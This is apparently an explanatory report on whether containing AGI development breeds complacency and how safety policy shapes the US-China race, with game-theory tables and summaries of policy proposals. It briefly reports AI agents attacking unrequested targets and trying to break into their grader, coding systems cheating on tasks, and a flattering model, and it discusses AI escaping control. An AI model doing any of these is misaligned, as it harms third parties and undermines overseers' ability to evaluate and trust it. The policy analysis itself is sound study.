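# Containing AGI development: whether it breeds complacency, and how safety policy affects the race

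## What containment, complacency and racing mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work as well as people can. Companies in the United States and elsewhere are openly trying to build it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). Some people want governments to limit or halt that work. They fear that AGI, or a superintelligence that might follow it and greatly exceed people at nearly all such work, could slip out of human control or help many more people build weapons of mass destruction. Others argue that nobody could enforce such a limit and that trying to would do harm. If a government or one of its advisers recommends containing AGI, does that make the world safer, or does it create false confidence while rivals press on?

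Limiting AGI development raises two separate worries. Rivals may keep going or even speed up, and the people who wanted the limit may stop watching for danger once they have it. Either can happen without the other. A government could hold back and lose ground to a rival but stay alert throughout, or every rival could comply while all of them neglected some danger that the limit did not cover. Evidence that rivals are racing is therefore not evidence of complacency, or vice versa.

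### Three meanings of "containment"

To engineers, containment means testing an AI system in a closed computing environment, cut off from the internet, so that whatever it does stays inside. Foreign-policy writers, who took the word from American strategy against the Soviet Union, use it to mean holding back a rival country, which in AI mostly means denying China advanced chips. Advocates of limits on AGI use it to mean restricting development itself. The argument about false confidence concerns this last meaning, and a "containment policy" here is one that limits, pauses or forbids the development of AI beyond some level.

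In Washington, these meanings of containment overlap. Several people there told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that the United States should tighten its export controls to get further ahead of China, and would then feel more comfortable slowing down (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). But an international limit would need China's consent, and China has good reason to be suspicious when countries that are trying to hold it back invite it to slow down.

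Containment need not be permanent. One form of it, pacing, slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The main alternative to containment is managed competition, which is based on the expectation that rivals will keep developing AI and aims to make that development safer through standards, audits, deterrence or incentives.

### Four kinds of complacency

People are complacent when they become less vigilant or prepare less because they believe a safeguard or policy has dealt with the danger. The word covers at least four kinds of behaviour.

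The most obvious form of complacency is neglecting to prepare for the policy's failure. A government that has signed a limit on AGI might spend less on detecting secret projects, or never write a plan for when the limit fails. This is closest to what critics of containment mean by false confidence.

In risk compensation, by contrast, people take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. For example, a developer with a dependable way to shut a system down might let it run longer and with less supervision. The safety measure may still be worth having. If it halves the chance of an accident in each run and the developer responds with 50% more runs, the expected number of accidents still falls by a quarter. It rises only if the developer more than doubles the number of runs.

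People can also mistake compliance with a rule for safety. Suppose a law caps the computing power used to train a model. A developer could stay under the cap but use more efficient methods to build a system as capable as those the law was meant to prevent. An inspector who checked only the computing power would find nothing wrong.

Lastly, people relax because the rules apply to somebody else. If a law covers the largest companies, smaller laboratories, customers and neighbouring governments may assume that the danger lies with those companies and that an authority is managing it.

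These problems can also arise under other policies. Managed competition relies on audits and standards, so it is at least as vulnerable to misplaced faith in formal compliance. Risk compensation is strongest where development continues, because a developer cannot run a halted project more recklessly. Critics who cite complacency as a reason to oppose a ban have to show that it would be worse under the ban than under the alternative. They also have to show that vigilance would fall by more than the danger did, since it is reasonable to watch a smaller danger less closely.

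### A race in one table

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, and accepts more risk, because it fears the other will arrive first. A small game with invented numbers shows how two governments can end up in a race that neither wants. The game is simplified from one that Abraham and colleagues use.

Countries A and B are working towards AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to hold back (develop at a pace that leaves room for safety work) or to race (move resources from safety to speed). Whoever gets AGI first gains 10 points, and the other gains 2 because it can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, that country has a three in four chance. If either races, each country loses 1 point, which stands for the extra danger of accident, misuse or war.

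If both hold back, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that races alone can expect three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, less the 1 point of harm: 7. The full table, with A's payoff first in each cell, looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

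Now raise the shared harm from 1 point to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back as well (6 against 5). If B races, A still does best by racing (3 against 1). Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a trust game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government believes the other will do. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence would be enough. This is why verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit, matters so much to the argument. Good verification can supply the confidence needed in a trust game, but in a prisoner's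 dilemma it helps only if something else, such as a penalty for cheating, changes the payoffs.

The same tables define the other terms. First-mover advantage is the extra gain for whoever develops the technology first, here 10 less 2, or 8 points. Unilateral restraint is one side slowing down while its rivals remain free to continue. If both countries are racing in the first table and A alone stops, A drops from 5 to 3 and B rises to 7. A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once, which moves both countries from 5 to 6. False confidence is a government's belief that it is in the top left-hand cell, with 6 points, when its rival's choice has put it one cell to the right.

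Managed competition, in these terms, tries to shrink the shared harm. If both countries are already racing in the second table, cutting the harm from 3 back to 1 raises each country's payoff from 3 to 5. If both were holding back, the same cut would restore the prisoner's dilemma and tempt both to race, which would lower each payoff from 6 to 5. So the effect of making racing safer depends partly on whether the rivals were already racing.

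Among other simplifications, the game assumes that somebody will build AGI, so "holding back" is much closer to pacing than to a permanent ban, under which nobody would collect the 10 points. It also assumes that both governments see the same payoffs, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their own model.

Experts would fill in the numbers very differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, does not impose a definition of "race" on its contributors, and they disagree about whether speed is the danger. Miles Brundage argues that it is, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might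 be more stable. Her view would lower the payoffs in the cell where both go slowly. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state safely attack a nuclear-armed equal, and if he is right, the military part of the first-mover advantage is smaller than many suppose. With the harm at 1 point, shrinking the first-mover advantage from 8 points to anything under 4 also turns the dilemma into a trust game. Karl Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true.

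### The competitors and the distance between them

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba and Xiaomi. The American and Chinese governments write the laws and decide who may buy which chips. Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that countries steer their firms, but firms also race one another at home. A US law that binds every American developer is therefore a common rule among those companies, but it is also unilateral restraint by the United States. It can ease the race among American companies without easing the race between countries.

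On one influential view, the room for such a law depends on the size of the American lead. In late November 2026, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months. Part of the gap in scores comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which counted somewhat against Chinese models. A nine-month lag would still be within the usual range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

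Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the top US and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. But a small difference in score can mean a long lag. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 of December 2025 scored about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the same month, yet a smaller OpenAI model had reached DeepSeek's level in April 2025, more than seven months earlier. The lag in months also depends on how it is calculated. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, because new models arrive in jumps, an analyst has to compare the lagging model with the nearest frontier model above it or below it, or fit smooth lines through both series.

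The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and had slipped to ninth by mid-September as newer models came out. Also in July, it scored 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Politicians can therefore cite credible figures to argue either that China has caught up or that it hasn't.

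Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, since after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Taken literally, this means a nine-month lead allows a pause of at most nine months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models have stayed months behind, Qian observes, yet Americans keep describing China as about to catch up, often citing advantages such as abundant electricity that do little for a country short of advanced chips. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", is an example. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A month later he was citing Chinese progress as a reason not to slow American development with too much regulation,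 according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. If Americans never feel that their lead is safe, widening it will not persuade them to slow down.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers cannot settle the question by comparing a world where AGI is contained with one where it is not. They have to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind bears on a different part of the question.

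A theorist can use a formal model to work out what follows from given payoffs, as in the tables above, and to catch reasoning mistakes, such as the belief that a safer race is always better. But the theorist cannot tell from the model whether the real harm is 1 point or 3. Researchers can isolate causes with experiments and war games by putting people in this kind of situation and changing one condition at a time. However, the stakes are artificial, and the players are seldom the people who would make the real decision. Surveys can cover more people, but they record only what people say they would do.

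The best-grounded studies of complacency concern other dangers, such as driving, where researchers can measure what people did after a safeguard was introduced. But drivers face their risks every day and learn from small accidents, while an AGI developer may get no such warning before a catastrophe. Earlier bans on technologies show whether states kept their promises when breaking them would have benefited them. How well that evidence applies to AGI depends on how visible the banned technology was. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nuclear programmes need facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Engineers who study verification can establish what an inspector could detect, but they cannot know whether a government would let the inspector in.

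The conduct of AI companies and governments is the only evidence that involves the actual competitors, with real money and power at stake. It is also the hardest to interpret, because there are few cases and each decision has several causes. For example, a company that pauses after an accident may be honouring a safety commitment, or may be doing what any company would do.

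## The case for containing AGI and the case for managing competition

Many people on both sides of this argument think that AI could escape human control and that a race makes this more likely. They disagree about whether rivals would ever stop together, and about what would happen to a country that stopped alone.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and control it, and strong public support for going ahead. The reasoning is that a superintelligence could do irreversible harm and nobody yet knows how to control one, so developers should have to show that it is safe before they build it. The prohibition is narrower than a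 ban on AGI, because a company could in principle build human-level AI and stop there. The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, one signatory has since proposed that the United States and China start by negotiating a cap on new data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts. The signatory expects the next stage of the race to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. That would need huge amounts of new computing power, so even a crude cap would delay it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than the Statement, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, insists that a limit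 must cover development everywhere and not only the release of finished products, because a system that its makers cannot control is already dangerous in the laboratory.

### Tegmark's reply to the "entente"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a strategic case for a limit in 2024. He was answering a plan that some of its supporters call the "entente". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that took its side. Tegmark's objection runs like this:

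1. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
2. If the United States races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Whoever finishes first will therefore probably lose control of the result, and both countries will lose.

Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a suicide race because, unlike in an arms race, nobody gains by winning. He would let companies sell any "tool AI" (AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals) that met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until a company could show, in numbers, that the risk was acceptably small, as the makers of medicines and nuclear reactors already must. Governments set such standards to protect their own citizens, so the United States and China could each begin without trusting the other. Later they could align their rules and press other countries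 to adopt them.

However, national rules would not protect anyone from an AGI built in another country. If Tegmark is right about control, an American ban would leave Americans exposed to a Chinese accident, so a common international rule matters from the start. Another problem is that a capable tool could help its user build AGI, and Tegmark accepts that the standards would have to restrict some tools too.

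Tegmark's case depends most on the first premise. Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control, and who fears a permanent AI-backed dictatorship more than extinction, might accept the gamble. He answers that without a convincing plan for control, the gamble makes no sense even for that person, presumably because an uncontrolled AGI would not protect democracy either.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

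Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without taking a view on how likely developers are to lose control. They ask what else follows from two assumptions made by people who want to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that there is no good reason to race unless both assumptions are true, though they do not claim that either is.

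If both are true, an American project to build superintelligence threatens China's survival, and China has reason to sabotage or attack it before it is finished. Chinese leaders can read that Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid the danger. China might not realise what is at stake, in which case there would be no rival to race against. The Americans might try to hide their progress, but the project would be too big. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, which means a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Tight security would not solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, it has more reason to attack.

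Even if the United States gets through all that, a system able to overpower every army on earth would be a mortal threat to its owner if it slipped out of control. It would also be unusually hard to control. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would have to grow too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave safety researchers just as little time to adapt. If the system did stay under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and that might end the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

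Katzke and Futerman conclude that superpowers face a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Even verification that is far from perfect could be enough, they add, because the worse a race would be, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

This last step is weaker than it looks, because a decisive advantage also makes it much worse to come second. In the simple two-country game, doubling the shared harm from 3 points to 6 would cut the confidence a government needs in its rival from two thirds to one third. Then doubling the first-mover advantage from 8 points to 16 would raise it back to two thirds.

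An example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports the same conclusion. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. They would hold back if verification cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, or if they counted other dangers of racing, such as an additional 15% chance that their project would start an equally disastrous war.

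The argument also applies only to superintelligence, so it does not support a ban on AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from being first to develop it.

### Three objections to a limit

The most common objection to containing AGI is that a limit cannot work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reported. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone", where inspectors could check compliance with a limit only by gaining access to military and economic secrets.

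Katzke and Futerman reply that a large superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work, and that a lack of political will is the bigger obstacle. If so, whether an agreement is feasible depends partly on whether people believe it is. Two governments that each expect an agreement to fail will not make one, even if both would have kept it.

Amodei also argues that a pause is undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. President Trump puts it more bluntly in remarks quoted in The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*: "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a careful competitor that stops gives the lead to a careless or hostile one, which makes the world more dangerous. This is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds every competitor, unless the rival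 is likely to cheat.

It also assumes that a lead in AI turns into power over other countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. It is also not obvious that the current leaders are the careful ones. In July 2026, a swarm of agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

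The objection closest to the worry about complacency is that containment replaces preparation. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI, like electricity, will change society over decades, and that people can keep it under control. The essay recommends resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It warns that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

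That is a claim about the damage a mistaken policy would do, not evidence that people who support limits stop preparing. A government could restrict the most powerful systems and also protect its hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks. But money and political attention are finite, so one effort might still crowd out the other. Finding out whether this happens would require studying what governments and companies do once a limit is in place.

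### A slow approach or a fast one

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a related complaint that going slowly may leave armed forces expecting transformative AI but not wanting to plan for it openly. She starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, rivals who cannot tell defence from attack assume the worst and arm as well. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

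A rival's AI progress could be harder to judge than its missiles, because it depends on data, code and private computer clusters that outsiders cannot count. The longer AGI takes to develop, the longer states must guess at each other's progress. Kreps thinks that once AGI arrives, it might help rival governments make fewer mistakes, because they could use it to forecast how others would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

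Her case for speed depends on openness. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a state could lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. But moving fast does not make anyone more open, and competitors in a race have strong reasons to hide their work. A slow but open approach would also reduce uncertainty about rivals' progress, so her argument supports transparency better than it supports speed.

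In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, starts with how companies already behave under pressure. He notes that in 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Better-organised testing may account for part of the change. But OpenAI also had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

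Brundage fears that such shortcuts will lead to much worse things as AI improves:

- automated weapons escalating a fight before people can intervene
- a state attacking first because it expects a rival's AI to defeat its defences
- terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon
- an AI system escaping human control

Yet he does not call for a ban. He wants common safety and security standards, audits that protect each side's secrets, and penalties that could include cutting off the chip supply of anyone who cheats. This is managed competition, though with much tougher enforcement than most companies face today.

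Kreps and Brundage also have very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's timetable would make the murky period long, so shortening it might be worth some risk. On Brundage's timetable the period is already short, and hurrying would gain little while leaving even less time for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. That fits Brundage's timetable better, although it does not show that his date is right.

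### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, which they propose as an alternative to both a treaty and an open race. Every AI power makes this threat and also faces it. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

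Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing ahead gives its rivals reason to interfere, since it endangers everybody if it loses control and endangers those rivals even if it keeps control. They believe that AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside. States would still compete by using AI to strengthen their armed forces and economies, and would track chips to keep them away from terrorists.

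Katzke and Futerman also expect a bid for dominance to provoke an attack. They treat this risk as a reason for an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack might keep the peace.

Sabotage can deter only if rivals spot a dangerous project in time and can tell it apart from ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and openness about data centres for this. Brundage doubts that visible signs alone would reveal whether chips were doing authorised work. A state that guessed wrong could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

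James Fearon, a political scientist, rejects the comparison between AI's military effects and those of nuclear weapons, which makes sabotage seem worth the risk. His chapter of the Kreps and Brundage collection cites *Superintelligence Strategy* among the works that make this comparison. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse at full scale. The defender could respond by cutting its command systems off from outside networks, using decoys, making its movements random, or even smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

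If AGI cannot overcome these obstacles, a rival getting it first does not justify panic, let alone a preventive attack. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, Fearon writes, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all AGI work everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

Even if Fearon is right, governments might not believe him, and Mueller warns that fear of a breakthrough alone could provoke an attack. He also notes that the victims of cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations may not know whom to blame. That makes retaliation a poor way to limit sabotage, which could spread well beyond the few projects that were supposed to provoke it.

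### Pacing, with a lead to protect

Amodei now also wants a slowdown, though not a halt. He cites the faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

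He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The value of any slowdown therefore depends on how people use the extra time.

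His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democracies then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Lastly, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, he added proposals for legislation. Common Dreams reports that these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

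Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so he combines pacing with measures to protect that lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protecting models against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another.

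These measures might buy time for the first two steps, but they make the third harder. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down, and The Standard reports that a Chinese state newspaper called his plan a "Cold War playbook". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get China to agree to a deal that slows both countries. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to drop it when China agrees, because China gains nothing by slowing down if the restrictions stay either way.

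Other critics doubt that a company in Anthropic's position should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei has long defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure others to copy them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that it could set an example just as well from second place.

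### A negotiated slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

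Under Plan A, the two governments would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each side would have to be able to verify the slowdown. Even with the slowdown, the economy might double in size every year, Kokotajlo suggests in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks researchers can probably work out how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, but only if they have enough time. He calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

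Semafor reports that people who want AI to advance faster have dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But a substantial chance of that would be enough to make the case for delay. Kokotajlo replies that he is not against growth, and that people who want to enjoy it need to avoid the risks.

It is harder to say how likely the two governments are to behave as Plan A requires. Plan A uses what the Lawfare podcast calls "scenario scrutiny", writing out step by step how a policy might work in practice. This can reveal a missing step, but it can't show that the steps are probable, because a consistent story may still never happen. Spreading power across countries at least offers China something better than permanent second place, but that also gives Americans who want to protect their lead grounds to reject the plan.

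### The facts in dispute

The positions depend partly on factual claims that can be tested, but evidence cannot settle some disagreements, such as how much risk of catastrophe people would accept to prevent a world under Chinese dominance.

| Claim | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to build AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive, lasting advantage | Coming second is very dangerous, so states have stronger reasons to race, to sabotage rivals or to seek a binding agreement | A country can afford to slow down and has little reason to attack a rival's project |
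| Developers cannot yet control superhuman AI, but could learn to with more time | A delay makes AI safer | Either control is already good enough and a delay wastes benefits, or more time will not help and only a permanent ban would |
| Competition makes developers neglect safety | Easing the race reduces danger even without a ban | Slowing down has to be justified on other grounds |
| The United States and China would each hold back if they expected the other to | Verification could make an agreement last | An agreement also needs penalties or rewards |
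| Outsiders can spot a forbidden project in time | Treaties and threats of sabotage can both work | Cheats may succeed, and innocent projects may come under attack |
| People prepare less once a limit is in place | Containment has a hidden cost, which supporters must weigh against the danger it removes | Governments can limit AI and prepare for it at the same time |

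## Models of when rivals race and when they hold back

Whether two rivals would stop together depends on how much each gains by getting ahead and how much both lose if something goes wrong. Since 2013, theorists have used mathematical models of these quantities to work out what purely self-interested rivals would do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be disastrous for every player.

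The results also depend on which choices the theorist gives the players. In some models the players can speed up or slow down but can't stop, so we can learn little from those models about whether a halt would last.

### Precautions as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the first of these models in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of ability and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

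A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team wins safely. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to win, which matters more the greater its enmity, meaning how much it hates to lose. But its AI will also be more dangerous if it wins. The more teams there are, the less likely any one of them is to win, so the less this danger deters it. In equilibrium, each team's precautions equal the range of possible abilities divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Greater enmity and more competitors therefore both make disaster more likely.

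Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when ability can be anything from 0 to 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, its level of precaution is only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own ability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks, so the danger is greatest if all the teams are weak.

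There are exceptions. If ability matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

The finding about knowledge assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead allows for luck. In its model, two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Not knowing how far a rival has got can also make people hurry, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give the Manhattan Project as an example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic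 bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by going slower. Nobody has to give up building AI to avoid a disaster, so the teams would not need a ban if they could agree to be careful. They choose their precautions only once, so they cannot use what they know about each other to reward restraint or punish cheating.

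### An AGI that somebody will build

The two-country game with payoffs of 10 and 2 is a special case of a model by Abraham and colleagues. In that model, *a* is the first-mover advantage, *c* is the shared loss if either country accelerates, and *x* is the chance that a country still comes first if only its rival accelerates, which is less than half.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*) × *a*. Everything depends on how that gain compares with the cost:

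- If (0.5 − *x*) × *a* is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If it is less than *c*, the game is a coordination game.

In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, racing alone is worth 0.25 × 8, or 2 points, which is why a shared cost of 1 gave a prisoner's dilemma. If extra effort adds little speed, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, then it is worth just 0.8 points. The same cost of 1 now gives a coordination game, even though the prize and the danger are unchanged. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, then they will" are assuming a prisoner's dilemma. That assumption may be wrong even if the prize is enormous.

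Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases, however great the harm, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one of them accelerates. A country whose rival is already racing therefore has nothing to lose by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second racer added more than 2 points of harm, each country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

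Governments choose more than once, so in the repeated version of the model, the countries decide in every round whether to race or hold back. Each round brings some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Because the choice repeats, each country can hold back for as long as the other does and threaten to race for good after the first breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a loss of 1 point, suppose ordinary AI progress earns both countries the same in each round whatever they do. A country that cheats gets one round before its rival reacts. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round, the head start is worth a tenth of 2 points, or 0.2. That is less than the 1-point loss the country brings on itself, so cheating leaves it worse off. If the chance is above 50%, the head start is worth more than the loss, and restraint collapses.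 A limit is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far off. Quick detection also makes a limit easier to sustain, since a round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond.

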